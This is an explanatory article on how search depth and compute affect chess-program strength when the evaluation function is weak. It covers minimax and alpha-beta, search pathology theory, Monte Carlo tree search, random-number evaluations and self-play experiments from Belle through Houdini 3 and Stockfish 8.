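# Search Compute and Playing Strength When the Evaluation Function Is Weak

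## What search and evaluation each do in a game-playing program

Most programs that play chess, checkers or Othello choose their moves with two components, a search and an evaluation function. The search examines possible sequences of moves by the program and its opponent. The evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops, without looking any further ahead. This design dates from the beginning of computer chess. A programmer can strengthen such a program by adding search or improving the evaluation function, and for decades faster hardware has made adding search the easy choice. Computer-chess researchers have argued since at least the 1980s about how much extra search helps when the evaluation function is poor.

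Search and evaluation can substitute for each other, and Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes both extremes. In Nim, players take matches from piles. A player can evaluate a position exactly by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is in a losing position. A program with this rule plays perfectly by looking one move ahead. No such rule is known for chess. A chess program could do without evaluation by following every line of play to the end of the game, but Shannon put the number of lines at about 10^120, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Practical programs search as far as time allows and then estimate the value of the positions they reach.

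### The evaluation function

Shannon's own example of an estimate was a weighted sum. For each feature of the position the program subtracts Black's count from White's, multiplies the difference by a weight, and adds up the results:

f = Σ weight × (White's count − Black's count)

In Shannon's evaluation function, a queen has a weight of 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, each subtract half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth of a point. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else. Shannon called the half and the tenth rough guesses, and he thought that any such chess principle probably has a counterexample. Later programs kept this form for half a century but added many more terms, and they usually expressed the score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. More recently, neural networks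 have replaced hand-written evaluation. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, removed the last of its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1.

### Minimax and alpha-beta

A ply is one move by one player, and a node is one position that the search visits. In a two-ply example adapted from Plaat's textbook on game programs, *Learning to Play* (2020), the program can play move A or move B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the positions after the replies to A at 3 and 6, and those after the replies to B at 2 and 9, where higher numbers favour the program. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so A is worth 3, B is worth 2, and the program plays A. This procedure, called minimax, starts at the deepest positions the program has enough computation to search and works back up to the current one, taking the minimum score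 where the opponent moves and the maximum where the program moves.

Minimax passes the score of a single position at the bottom of the tree up to the top unchanged, without averaging. This matters when the evaluation function is weak, because one wrong score can change the program's move. In the example, if the evaluation function had wrongly scored the 2 as a 4, the program would have played B, but an error of the same size on the 9 would have made no difference. Plaat writes that minimax does not smooth unreliable scores and can enlarge their errors, but that deeper search seldom makes play worse in practice.

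Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer as full minimax with less work. Suppose the program has found that move A is worth 3. It turns to B, and the first reply it examines scores 2. B can now be worth at most 2, so the program skips the other reply, which leads to the position scored 9. Alpha and beta are the two bounds the search uses to detect such cases. If every position has *w* moves and the search goes *d* plies deep, full minimax evaluates *w*^*d* final positions. Plaat shows that the smallest tree that still proves the answer has *w*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *w*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1 of them, where the brackets round up and down. For ten moves and six plies, that is 1,999 positions instead of 1,000,000, so a program can search about twice as deep with the same effort.

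Alpha-beta saves more work when it examines good moves first, and with the worst ordering it saves nothing. Programs therefore search to depth one, then two, then three, and use the best moves from each round to order the next. Plaat reports that strong programs try the best move first at more than 90% of nodes. Because alpha-beta returns the same result as a full minimax search to the same depth, it doesn't correct inaccurate scores from the evaluation function.

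### Extensions and reductions

A search that stops at the same depth everywhere will sometimes stop in the middle of an exchange, where the evaluation is misleading. In Shannon's example, White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to recapture, so an evaluation function applied between the two moves scores White as a queen ahead. Shannon proposed evaluating only quiescent positions, those with no pending capture or check, and following forcing lines until they reach one. Later programmers added singular extensions, which search deeper wherever a position's value depends on one move.

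These devices help, but a position can look quiet when it isn't. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes an endgame in which White can win material through a series of exchanges. At the end Black is not in check and has nothing to capture, so a program may treat the position as settled and score it at six or seven pawns in White's favour. But Black then has a quiet king move that attacks a bishop and a knight at once, wins one of them and draws. White can also delay the exchanges with harmless checks, which push the refutation further from the root of the tree. More search corrects the evaluation function's mistake here, provided that it reaches the king move and its consequences.

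Reductions instead make the search shallower along some lines. With late move reductions, a program searches the first few moves on its ordered list to full depth and the rest less deeply. It may miss something that plain alpha-beta would find at the same nominal depth, but it can use the saved effort to search deeper elsewhere. A reported depth of 20 plies then means 20 plies along some lines and far fewer along others.

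### Measuring strength and search

Chess players and programmers measure strength on the Elo scale. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 gives just under 76%. The inverse formula, D = 400 · log₁₀(E/(1−E)), converts a match score E into a rating difference D. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) reports that a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scores roughly 80%, which corresponds to a lead of about 241 points.

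The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* stresses that ratings come only from results and are relative to the opponents played. A match between two copies of one program measures their difference in rating but does not place either on the human scale. Lopsided matches give imprecise estimates of that difference. A score of 95% corresponds to 512 rating points and a score of 97% to 604, so scoring two more points in a hundred games raises the estimate by more than 90 rating points.

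The effective branching factor is how many times more nodes a search needs to go one ply deeper. A chess position typically has 30 to 40 legal moves. According to Regan, alpha-beta with good move ordering lowers the effective branching factor to about 6, and late move reductions can bring it below 2.

The branching factor is what connects gains per ply with gains per doubling of compute. If one more ply multiplies the nodes by 5.5, it costs log₂(5.5) = 2.46 doublings. Hence

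Elo per doubling = Elo per ply ÷ log₂(effective branching factor)

Monty Newborn, an early researcher in computer chess, suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program would raise its rating by about 100 points. At a branching factor of 5.5, searching one ply deeper takes about 2.46 doublings, so his estimate matches a gain of 250 points per ply (250 ÷ 2.46 is about 102).

Leaving out this step makes old and new figures look further apart than they are. In *Computer Chess Strength*, forum member "bob" estimated that an extra ply adds about 50 Elo in later programs and often takes less than a doubling of time. In *History has shown that one gets 200 elo for each ply*, another member, mjlef, gave typical branching factors of about 2 for programs with reductions and about 6 for traditional ones. These are practitioners' estimates, not experimental results, but they illustrate the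 arithmetic.

| Elo per ply | Effective branching factor | Doublings per ply | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.5 | 2.46 | 102 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 50 | 1.8 | 0.85 | 59 |

The playing strength gained from searching one ply deeper has fallen by a factor of five, while the gain from doubling search compute has fallen only by about half. Much of the fall per ply is because each additional ply now takes less compute and examines fewer moves.

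### Ways for an evaluation function to be weak

An evaluation function can be weak in several ways, and more search may not affect them all equally. It may make random errors, scoring one position half a pawn too high and another a third of a pawn too low, with no pattern. Or it may make systematic errors, misjudging a whole class of positions in the same direction. In Regan's endgame, White has a bishop and knight against a rook. Counting the pieces puts White one to two pawns ahead, but tables of perfect play show a draw. A program that scores by material will tend to overrate White in other drawn endings with those pieces too.

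In either case, the errors matter only if they change the order in which the program ranks its moves. Regan points out that a program can transform its scores in any way that preserves this order without changing its play. Overrating every position in the tree by two pawns is therefore harmless, but overrating only some of them is harmful because a maximising search will favour moves that lead to those positions. A small class of misjudged positions is not necessarily a small handicap. The Chessprogramming wiki records an observation by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, that a player's practical strength depends chiefly on the quality of its worst moves rather than its best or average ones.

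The remaining kind of weakness is slowness. An evaluation function may judge positions well but take so long that the program visits far fewer of them. Plaat notes that programmers often tuned hand-written functions for speed instead of accuracy. The same trade-off arose when Stockfish dropped its hand-written function. Uski reports in *Stockfish 16.1* that, on one user's six-core machine, the program fell from 12.0 million nodes per second in version 16 to 6.8 million in version 16.1. The release notes list a new network architecture among the changes, so heavier evaluation is the likely cause. Yet the new version was stronger, by up to 27 Elo in the developers' tests and by about 10 in Uski's estimate. The slowdown amounts to 0.82 of a doubling in speed. If a doubling was worth 50 Elo at that level, the other changes had to add about 41 Elo to offset it.

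### Nodes, instructions and FLOP

Stockfish 16.1 therefore gets much more out of each node it searches than version 16 does, but only slightly more out of each second. A node count doesn't measure how long each node takes. It suits experiments on one program with a fixed evaluation function, because time is then roughly proportional to nodes, but it is misleading when comparing programs with different evaluation functions.

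A count of instructions, the elementary operations a processor carries out, includes the work of judging each position, but also everything else the program does. Regan describes a way of storing the board as 64-bit numbers that lets a program update a rook's available squares in two machine cycles. A program that steps along the board square by square uses more instructions for the same search. Floating-point operations (FLOP) are the usual measure for neural networks, but they are almost useless for a classical chess program, which works in whole numbers and can run for hours with a FLOP count near zero.

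Regan notes that chess programs get less than the full benefit of extra processor cores, so doubling the cores usually less than doubles the amount of search.

### Slope and level

Plotting rating against search compute for one program with a fixed evaluator gives its rating curve. Over a limited range a straight line on a logarithmic scale describes it well enough:

R = a + b · log₂(C)

R is the rating and C is the search compute. The number *a* sets the height of the curve, and *b* is its slope, the Elo gained per doubling of compute. Counting in thousands of nodes instead of single nodes changes *a* but not *b*, so for a fixed program the slope is safer to carry from one study to another.

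A worse evaluation function can lower the level of the rating curve, its slope or both, and the consequences differ. Suppose that a program with a poor evaluator has a rating of R = 2000 + 80 · log₂(C), where C is compute, and one with a good evaluator has a rating of R = 2200 + 80 · log₂(C). At equal compute, the program with the poor evaluator is always 200 points behind, and it needs 2.5 more doublings, or 5.7 times the compute, to catch up. If the good program's slope is 100, the gap is 280 points at C = 16, where the poor program needs 3.5 more doublings to catch up, and the gap keeps growing with compute. If the good program's slope is 60, the gap shrinks until the two ratings are equal at C = 1,024.

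In a self-published study, Alsakka (2026) froze a small neural network for chess and gave it increasing amounts of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows its tree towards promising moves. The rating rose from 2734 at 800 simulations per move to 2967 at 12,800, a gain of 233 points over four doublings, or about 58 points per doubling. This rate is only a local approximation, because extending it back to a single simulation gives a rating of about 2170, while the network scored 2448 with no search.

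The slope generally shrinks as C grows. Heinz had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself and found diminishing returns from extra depth with 95% statistical confidence. How fast the slope shrinks seems to depend on the evaluation function. Guid and Bratko (2007) ran three chess programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and concluded that diminishing returns depend on the function's quality. The values of *a* and *b* are therefore specific to a particular evaluator and range of compute.

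Three questions about *b* matter when evaluation is weak: whether it is positive, so that more search makes the program stronger; whether it is as large as in rules of thumb such as Newborn's 100 points per doubling; and whether a value measured with one evaluator holds for another. A program's *b* can be clearly positive but smaller than the rule of thumb and different from the value measured with another evaluator. Someone who measures 80 points per doubling on a good program and applies the figure to a poor one is assuming that *b* is the same for both, and the poor program's steady improvement with search is not evidence for that assumption.

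## What theory says about searching deeper with a faulty evaluation

In some simple games the slope *b* is negative, so a program that searches deeper plays worse, which researchers call search pathology. Dana Nau and Don Beal discovered it independently around 1980, when experience with chess programs already suggested that deeper search improves play. Beal had hoped to prove that the values minimax passes up the tree are more reliable than the evaluation function's own scores. In his model they were slightly less reliable, a result he called "disappointing", as Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko recount in *Search versus Knowledge*.

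### The model games

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) analyses games without draws, so every position is a forced win for one side. All positions have the same number of moves. In a critical position, where the choice of move matters, *m* moves keep the win and *n* moves lose it. The evaluation function gives each position a whole-number score between 0 and some maximum. Its errors are independent across positions and follow the same distribution everywhere in the tree.

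Nau proved that, for almost every such evaluation function and all but finitely many values of *m* and *n*, the chance of choosing a correct move tends to *m*/(*m* + *n*) as the search gets deeper, which is the same as the chance when picking moves at random. Deeper search makes it more likely that all the moves in a critical position receive the same minimax value, so the program has no basis for choosing among them. Only searching to the end of the game avoids this problem.

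In Beal's simpler model, the evaluation function labels each position a win or a loss and gets the same proportion wrong at every depth of the tree. Judea Pearl studied a game in which players take turns cutting a board of ones and zeros into equal pieces and keeping one piece, until a single square remains and decides the winner. If the squares are filled in at random, neighbouring positions are related only through the squares they share. Levene and Fenner (2001) report in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* that Pearl and Nau both found that pathology almost always appears in uniform trees with independent errors once the error rate exceeds a low threshold.

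### A worked example

Suppose that every position offers two moves and that 61.8% of positions are wins for the side to move. This share stays the same at every level of the tree. The side to move loses only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, so if *p* is the share of wins at one level, the share one level higher is 1 − *p*². Solving *p* = 1 − *p*² gives *p* = 0.618. With any other starting share, nearly all positions near the top of a deep tree would have the same result.

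The evaluation function labels each final position a win or a loss and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. Let *x*_d be the probability that a *d*-ply search labels a won position as lost, and *y*_d the probability that it labels a lost position as won. Both are 0.1 at depth zero.

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The search gets the label right only if it labels both of those correctly, so

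*y*_(d+1) = 1 − (1 − *x*_d)²

In a won position, at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Both moves do so in 23.6% of won positions, and exactly one does in the other 76.4%. The search makes a mistake only if it labels both resulting positions as wins for the opponent:

*x*_(d+1) = 0.236 · *y*_d² + 0.764 · *y*_d · (1 − *x*_d)

After one ply, the error rate is *y* = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for lost positions and *x* = 0.236 · 0.01 + 0.764 · 0.09 = 0.071 for won positions. Weighting these by the shares of lost and won positions gives an average error of 11.7%.

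The last column of the table gives the program's chance of choosing correctly in a position with one winning and one losing move, if it guesses when the two moves have equal labels. For a *d*-ply search this is 1 − (*x*_(d−1) + *y*_(d−1))/2.

| Search depth | Won positions mislabelled | Lost positions mislabelled | Average error | Correct move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
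| 1 | 7.1% | 19.0% | 11.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 13.7% | 14.1% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 26.6% | 16.0% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 82.0% |

The first ply is very useful because it lets the program compare its moves. Every further ply in the table makes the choice worse. The evaluation function labels 59.4% of the final positions as wins instead of 61.8%, and minimax magnifies the discrepancy. The search labels only 7% of positions as wins after 16 plies and more than 99% after 17. At these depths, both moves almost always get the same label, as in Nau's theorem, so the program is guessing again.

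When errors are small, the recursion reduces to *y*_(d+1) ≈ 2*x*_d and *x*_(d+1) ≈ 0.764*y*_d, so two extra plies multiply the errors by about 1.53. With *b* moves per position, the factor is *b* times the share of won positions that have only one winning move. Errors therefore shrink with depth if that share is below 1/*b*, a condition Schrüfer published in 1986. When a position has several winning moves, the search judges it lost only if it misjudges all of them.

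Searching deeper with a faulty evaluation increases errors only in lost positions. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, compared one ply of search with a direct evaluation of the same position. If the evaluation is wrong 10% of the time and the player has two moves, searching reduces the error rate to 9% when one move wins and to 1% when both do, but raises it to 19% when neither does. Any game that both players can win contains lost positions, so they argue that every interesting game is pathological in places.

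### Why real games mostly escape

Nau noted that chess and checkers did not appear to be pathological, and suspected that other factors were overriding a tendency present in most game trees. Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, proposed that neighbouring positions in real games have similar values. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) credits Nau with showing that a strong enough dependence of this kind removes the pathology.

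A change to the example above shows how much this matters. The two moves, the 10% error rate and the independent errors stay the same, but now every position after the winning move is won for the program and every position after the losing move is lost. The program chooses correctly 90% of the time with one ply of search, 97.2% with three plies and 99.7% with five. Each side of the tree has many positions with the same true value, so the search can find the right move despite a few wrong labels.

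Pearl accepted that similar values would help but doubted that chess has enough of them, since a player can spoil almost any position with one bad move. He thought deeper search helps in chess because of traps, which are lines that end the game early. A search that reaches checkmate has an exact value for that line, and the values just above it in the tree are more reliable than those elsewhere. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites an analysis in which a pathological tree becomes normal once each position has more than a certain probability of ending the game.

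A third explanation concerns how the models treat errors. In Beal's model, the evaluation function is as likely to misjudge a large advantage as a small one. *Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) summarises a model that Luštrek developed with Bratko and Gams, in which positions have real-number values and the evaluation function adds Gaussian noise to them. If the noise has a standard deviation of one pawn, it reverses the sign of a half-pawn advantage 31% of the time, but of a two-pawn advantage only 2.3% of the time. Each move changes the value by a limited amount, so a deeper search from a balanced position reaches more positions where one side is clearly winning, and the evaluation function confuses wins with losses less often there. Luštrek, Bratko and Gams found that this alone was enough to remove the pathology.

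Their model also suggests how minimax can reduce errors. Suppose a position's value is the higher of two moves' scores. If the evaluation function underrates the better move, the other move's score may be higher and offset part of the error. If it overrates the better move, the other score usually makes no difference. On balance, the weaker move pulls the result towards the true value. This works less well when the evaluation function has few possible scores, because minimax discards the extremes at each level until only two values are left, and the tree then behaves like Beal's. A larger branching factor makes the extremes disappear in fewer levels.

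All these explanations assume that the evaluation function's errors are independent, but in practice they seldom are. Zuckerman and his co-authors concede that a function that misjudges a position will probably also misjudge the positions that follow it. In the modified example, suppose that the evaluation function gets each side of the tree either entirely right or, with probability 10%, entirely wrong. The program then chooses correctly 90% of the time at every depth, because when one label is wrong, the other labels on that side are wrong too and can't correct it. Similarity between positions makes search more useful against random errors, but it can also spread a systematic error through the whole subtree.

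### Bias in minimax values

Sadikov and his co-authors tested the explanations on a real endgame, king and rook against king, which has 28,056 positions when symmetrical ones are counted once. Their database gave the exact number of moves to checkmate, at most 16, for every won position. They added Gaussian noise to these numbers, with standard deviations from 0.25 to 20 moves, and ran minimax searches of up to 32 plies. The search could recognise stalemate and the loss of the rook but not checkmate, so it had to rely on the noisy numbers to make progress.

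Neighbouring positions in this endgame have related values, and White has many chances to blunder. According to the earlier explanations, deeper search should therefore have made the values more accurate. At best they improved slightly or stayed about as inaccurate as before, and with a lot of noise they got steadily worse. White's play still improved with moderate noise. When White played out all 25,233 won positions against a perfect defence, it took fewer moves beyond the minimum as the search got deeper. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25 moves, White played almost perfectly without any search. When the standard deviation was above 3 moves, White could not force mate within the 50 moves allowed.

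The explanation is a bias in the values. White always had the last move in these searches and chose the line with the shortest apparent distance to mate. If several lines are equal and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of one move, the lowest score is on average 0.56 moves too low with two lines and 1.54 moves too low with ten. Choosing at higher levels of the tree doesn't undo this, because all the values there are already too optimistic. But if the bias is about the same for every move, it doesn't change their order. Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average bias and found that the remaining error fell sharply with depth.

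For noise below 3 moves, play then stopped improving at a level that depended on the evaluation function. A rating curve would be flat from that point, even as the search grew deeper. An ordinary chess program would keep improving, because a 32-ply search that recognised checkmate would solve every position in this endgame. The experiment measures how much searching improves play with a noisy evaluation function when exact results give almost no help. These conditions are closer to the middle of a chess game, where few lines reach checkmate, than to a normal endgame search.

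The bias is harmless only if it is roughly equal for all the moves being compared. As the figures for two and ten lines show, it grows with the number of choices, so a move that leaves White many options will look better than an equally good move that leaves few. Chess programs also extend some lines and shorten others, so the last choice may be White's in one line and Black's in another, which biases their scores in opposite directions. Sadikov and his co-authors always ended their searches on White's choice and listed mixed endings as a question for further work.

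### How common pathology is in real games

In real games, deeper search can improve play overall but still lead to worse decisions in some positions, an effect called pathology. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) studied artificial trees, two chess endgames, the sliding-tile 8-puzzle and a modified version of the African board game Kalah. They found pathological positions in all three games. In the artificial trees, pathology was more common and more severe when each position had more moves, the evaluation had fewer possible scores and neighbouring positions were less similar.

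Zuckerman and his co-authors report that 5.5–9.2% of positions in the study's chess endgames were pathological, as were 19.7% in the 8-puzzle. Deeper search still improved play in the chess endgames overall. Kalah was pathological throughout the game when players had enough moves to choose from, which made it the first real game found to behave this way consistently. However, the experimenters had changed the rules to let players "move" from an empty pit, which kept the number of moves constant, and to remove the extra turn for ending in their own store. Both changes make Kalah more like the uniform trees of the theory.

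A program can avoid some of the damage if it has an estimate of how unreliable its evaluation function is. Zuckerman and colleagues wrote a version of minimax that tracks an estimated error for each value and uses the direct evaluation wherever searching would increase the error. In 5,000 of Pearl's random board-splitting games, with a 20% error rate, it made over 20% more correct decisions than plain minimax at a depth of seven plies. It also beat minimax at every depth tested in modified Kalah. But it needs error estimates for positions that alpha-beta pruning would skip, so it can't search as deeply, and in a game with little pathology it gains very little in return.

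### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search averages many results where minimax passes up a single score, so one might expect it to cope better with bad evaluations. In its most widely used form, UCT, the program repeatedly walks down the tree from the current position, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

average result so far + *c* · √(log *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of visits to the position after the move, and *c* is a constant that controls how much the program explores moves it has rarely tried. When the program reaches a new position, it evaluates that position, includes the result in the averages along the path, and starts again.

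Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed that UCT can be pathological too. In their artificial games, one move in each won position always keeps the win, and each other move loses with a probability called the critical rate. They drew the evaluation scores from the distribution of Stockfish 13's scores in won and lost chess positions, generated 500 games for each setting, and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations.

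At a critical rate of 1, where every won position has only one winning move, more search eventually led to worse choices in every setting. At 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per position and a large *c*, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. Minimax with alpha-beta was also pathological in the same games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's games, but those games had to be small enough to fit in memory.

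Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that UCT can be pathological with a perfect evaluation function. If *c* is large enough, the search spreads evenly over the tree instead of concentrating on good moves. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, about two-thirds of the positions at large even depths are wins for the program, whether its first move was right or wrong. The averages for the two moves therefore converge, although every evaluation is correct. The proof requires a *c* of about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 nodes, compared with about 1.4 in the standard formula, but the experiments showed pathology at much lower values.

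It is unclear how far this carries over to chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan used 20-ply Stockfish searches in place of exact results and found critical rates above 0.9 in 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled. However, they ignored draws and counted a move as losing whenever it changed the sign of the score, which an inaccuracy worth a fraction of a pawn can do in a balanced position. Their artificial games also keep one critical rate throughout, while in chess the rate varies between positions. They have not demonstrated the effect in a real game, and they advise anyone using UCT to plot performance against search effort before relying on more search.

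### Random numbers as evaluations

Beal and Smith (1994) tested a chess program whose evaluation function returned random numbers. It played random moves with a one-ply search, but its strength rose rapidly as the search got deeper. Random numbers contain no information about the position, so such an evaluation function ought to be the hardest case for search.

Part of such a gain could come from checkmates, since a deeper search sees more of them. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes how Beal and Smith controlled for this. Their comparison program searched to the same depth and recognised finished games, but scored every other position as zero and broke ties at random, so any advantage over it had to come from the random numbers. The games ignored the fifty-move rule and draws by repetition, and after 200 moves the player with more material won. The wiki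 reports that a five-ply search won all 100 games against a player making random moves, but it is unclear from the wiki whether that search used random numbers or zeros.

Beal and Smith also added random numbers worth less than a pawn to an evaluation function that counted material. At five plies, this program scored 63% against the same program without the random numbers, a lead of about 90 Elo. When both programs followed captures to the end before counting material, the score rose to 97%, or about 600 Elo. Without that step, misjudged exchanges probably decided many of the games and masked the effect of the random numbers.

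The gain comes from the number of moves available to each side. Suppose a program searches two plies and must choose between a move that leaves the opponent 5 replies and one that leaves 20. It gives all 25 resulting positions random scores, and each move is worth the lowest score among its replies. The lowest of the 25 scores is equally likely to belong to any of them, so 80% of the time it falls among the 20 replies and the program chooses the more restrictive move. At three plies, the program also takes the highest score among its own next moves, so having more of them raises the value of a line. This is the same bias as in the rook endgame, but here it differs from move to move, and those differences are the only thing guiding the program.

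Levene and Fenner (1995) proved the two-ply case, assuming that a chess move is better the more it restricts the opponent. Their later paper extended the argument to any depth. One move dominates another if, at every later level of the tree, it leaves the opponent no more choices and the player no fewer. They proved that a search with random evaluations is more likely to choose a dominating move, provided that positions at the same level below a given move all have the same number of moves. Chess and Othello players know the advice to restrict the opponent and keep their own options open, and Shannon's evaluation function rewarded mobility directly.

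Nau's trees lack this information because every position has the same number of moves, so random evaluations give each move the same chance of being chosen at any search depth. Levene and Fenner suspect that this uniformity is one cause of the pathology in the early models. They cite Michon's result that trees with a suitably varied number of moves are not pathological under otherwise similar assumptions.

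Levene and Fenner's guarantee that deeper search helps holds only if each move is clearly good or bad, the good moves give the player far more later choices and the opponent far fewer, the random numbers come from a wide enough range, and the search goes at least two plies deeper. They also give an example in which neither of two moves dominates the other. The program chooses one when there are two possible scores and the other when there are three or more.

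Beal and Smith's result therefore shows that search can give a chess program useful information that its evaluation function lacks. It doesn't give a slope that applies to other programs, because all the players in these matches were weak and a perfect score against random moves sets no upper limit on the rating difference. The effect also depends on the game, since the same procedure would favour the worse moves where having more choices is a disadvantage.

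An evaluation function with a systematic error can be worse than random numbers. Random numbers favour no particular kind of position, so the mobility effect can show through, whereas a systematic error pulls the search in one direction. A program that gave its own rooks no value would trade one for a pawn, and searching deeper would help it find more ways to do so, until the search was deep enough to see the material or the game it would lose as a result. Even strong Go networks have had such errors, with blind spots for whole classes of positions.

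## Matches in which only the amount of search changes

The most direct way to measure the slope of a rating curve is to play a program against a copy of itself that searches more. Both copies use the same evaluation function, so any difference in their results comes from search or chance. Ken Thompson introduced these self-play matches in the early 1980s with Belle, his chess machine, then the world computer champion.

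### Belle and its successors

Thompson matched versions of Belle that differed by one ply, from three plies against four up to seven against eight, and played 20 games at each step. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that the deeper version was stronger by 246 Elo on average. In a second experiment, Thompson and Joe Condon had six versions searching four to nine plies play one another, with 20 games per pairing. The average gain was 217 Elo per ply. Regan describes this as diminishing returns beyond depth seven, while Heinz found only a slight hint of them, from depth six onwards.

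Twenty games are too few to settle the matter. In the first experiment, the three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which corresponds to a gap of 241 Elo. The four-ply version then scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version, a gap of 168. The gain seems to have dropped by about 70 points, but Heinz gives the standard error of a score *w* over *n* games as

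s = √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*)

and the true score lies within about 1.96 standard errors of *w* with 95% confidence. For the first match the range is 62.5% to 97.5%, or 89 to 636 Elo. For the second it is 20 to 426 Elo. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so the drop could easily be chance.

Over the next fifteen years, other programmers found similar gains of 195 Elo per ply for Hitech, 228 for Phoenix and about 200 for The Turk. Two experiments varied time or speed instead of depth. TechMate gained 156 Elo per doubling of time, and Zugzwang gained 109 per doubling of speed over nine doublings. At Belle's branching factor of about 5.5, a gain of 200 to 246 Elo per ply amounts to 81 to 100 per doubling, so most of these results roughly agree with each other and with Newborn's rule of 100 points.

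However, most of the matches had only 16 to 80 games, and Heinz concluded that none of the experiments measured the gains reliably. He estimated that detecting diminishing returns takes at least 1,000 games per match. With that many games, a score of 72.5% implies a difference in strength of between 145 and 193 Elo.

### Fritz 6

Heinz then ran matches of that size between two copies of Fritz 6. He limited the depth of their iterative deepening, but Fritz still extended some lines and shortened others as in normal play. The copies had equal memory and no endgame tables, and they played each opening twice with colours reversed. As a check, Heinz had two identical eight-ply copies play 2,500 games, and White scored 51.4%.

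| Depths in plies | Games | Deeper copy won | Draws | Deeper copy lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
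| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The value of an extra ply halved between seven and twelve plies. Heinz's 95% ranges for the last four matches lie entirely below those for the first two, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. He thought it very unlikely, but could not rule out, that the gain was constant from five to eight plies and then constant at a lower level from eight to twelve.

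The deeper copy's losses stayed close to 11% throughout, while many of its wins turned into draws.

Later evidence at greater depth is more limited. In *Diminishing return*, a forum member, Rebel, reported that the program ProDeo was 93 Elo stronger at 15 plies than at 14, in games that took 87 minutes on average. The match had only 101 games, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 30 to 170 Elo.

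### The Houdini 3 and Stockfish 8 ladders

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos measured the gain per doubling directly by fixing the number of nodes per move instead of the depth. He played Houdini 3, one of the strongest programs of its time, against a copy with twice as many nodes, then doubled both limits and repeated the match. He ran about 5,000 games per match for the shortest searches and about 1,000 for the longest.

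*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a similar ladder for Stockfish 8, which still had a hand-written evaluation function. Its matches used time limits, starting with 90 seconds for 40 moves against 45 seconds, and the author converted the times to nodes. The Stockfish node counts are about 7% higher than those in the table.

| Nodes per move | Houdini 3 Elo gain | Houdini 3 draws | Stockfish 8 Elo gain |
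|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 | 16% | – |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 280 | 18% | 335 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 | 23% | 201 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 | 27% | 277 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 | 33% | 86 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 156 | 38% | 175 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 | 43% | 53 |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 134 | 47% | 67 |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 115 | 51% | 108 |
| 1 to 2 million | 93 | 57% | 35 |
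| 2 to 4 million | 79 | 61% | 28 |
| 4 to 8 million | 78 | 64% | 20 |
| 8 to 16 million | 68 | 67% | 14 |

Houdini's slope falls steadily, from 303 Elo per doubling to 79 between 2 and 4 million nodes and 68 at the top. Newborn's figure of 100 fits only near a million nodes per move. Below that it is too low, by a factor of three at the bottom of the ladder, and above it is too high. Laskos suggested an approximate formula for a doubling from *N* to 2*N* nodes:

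Elo gain ≈ 18,100 / (ln *N*)²

The formula gives 71 Elo for *N* = 8.2 million, close to the measured 68. He warned that the formula fails below about a thousand nodes and above about a hundred billion.

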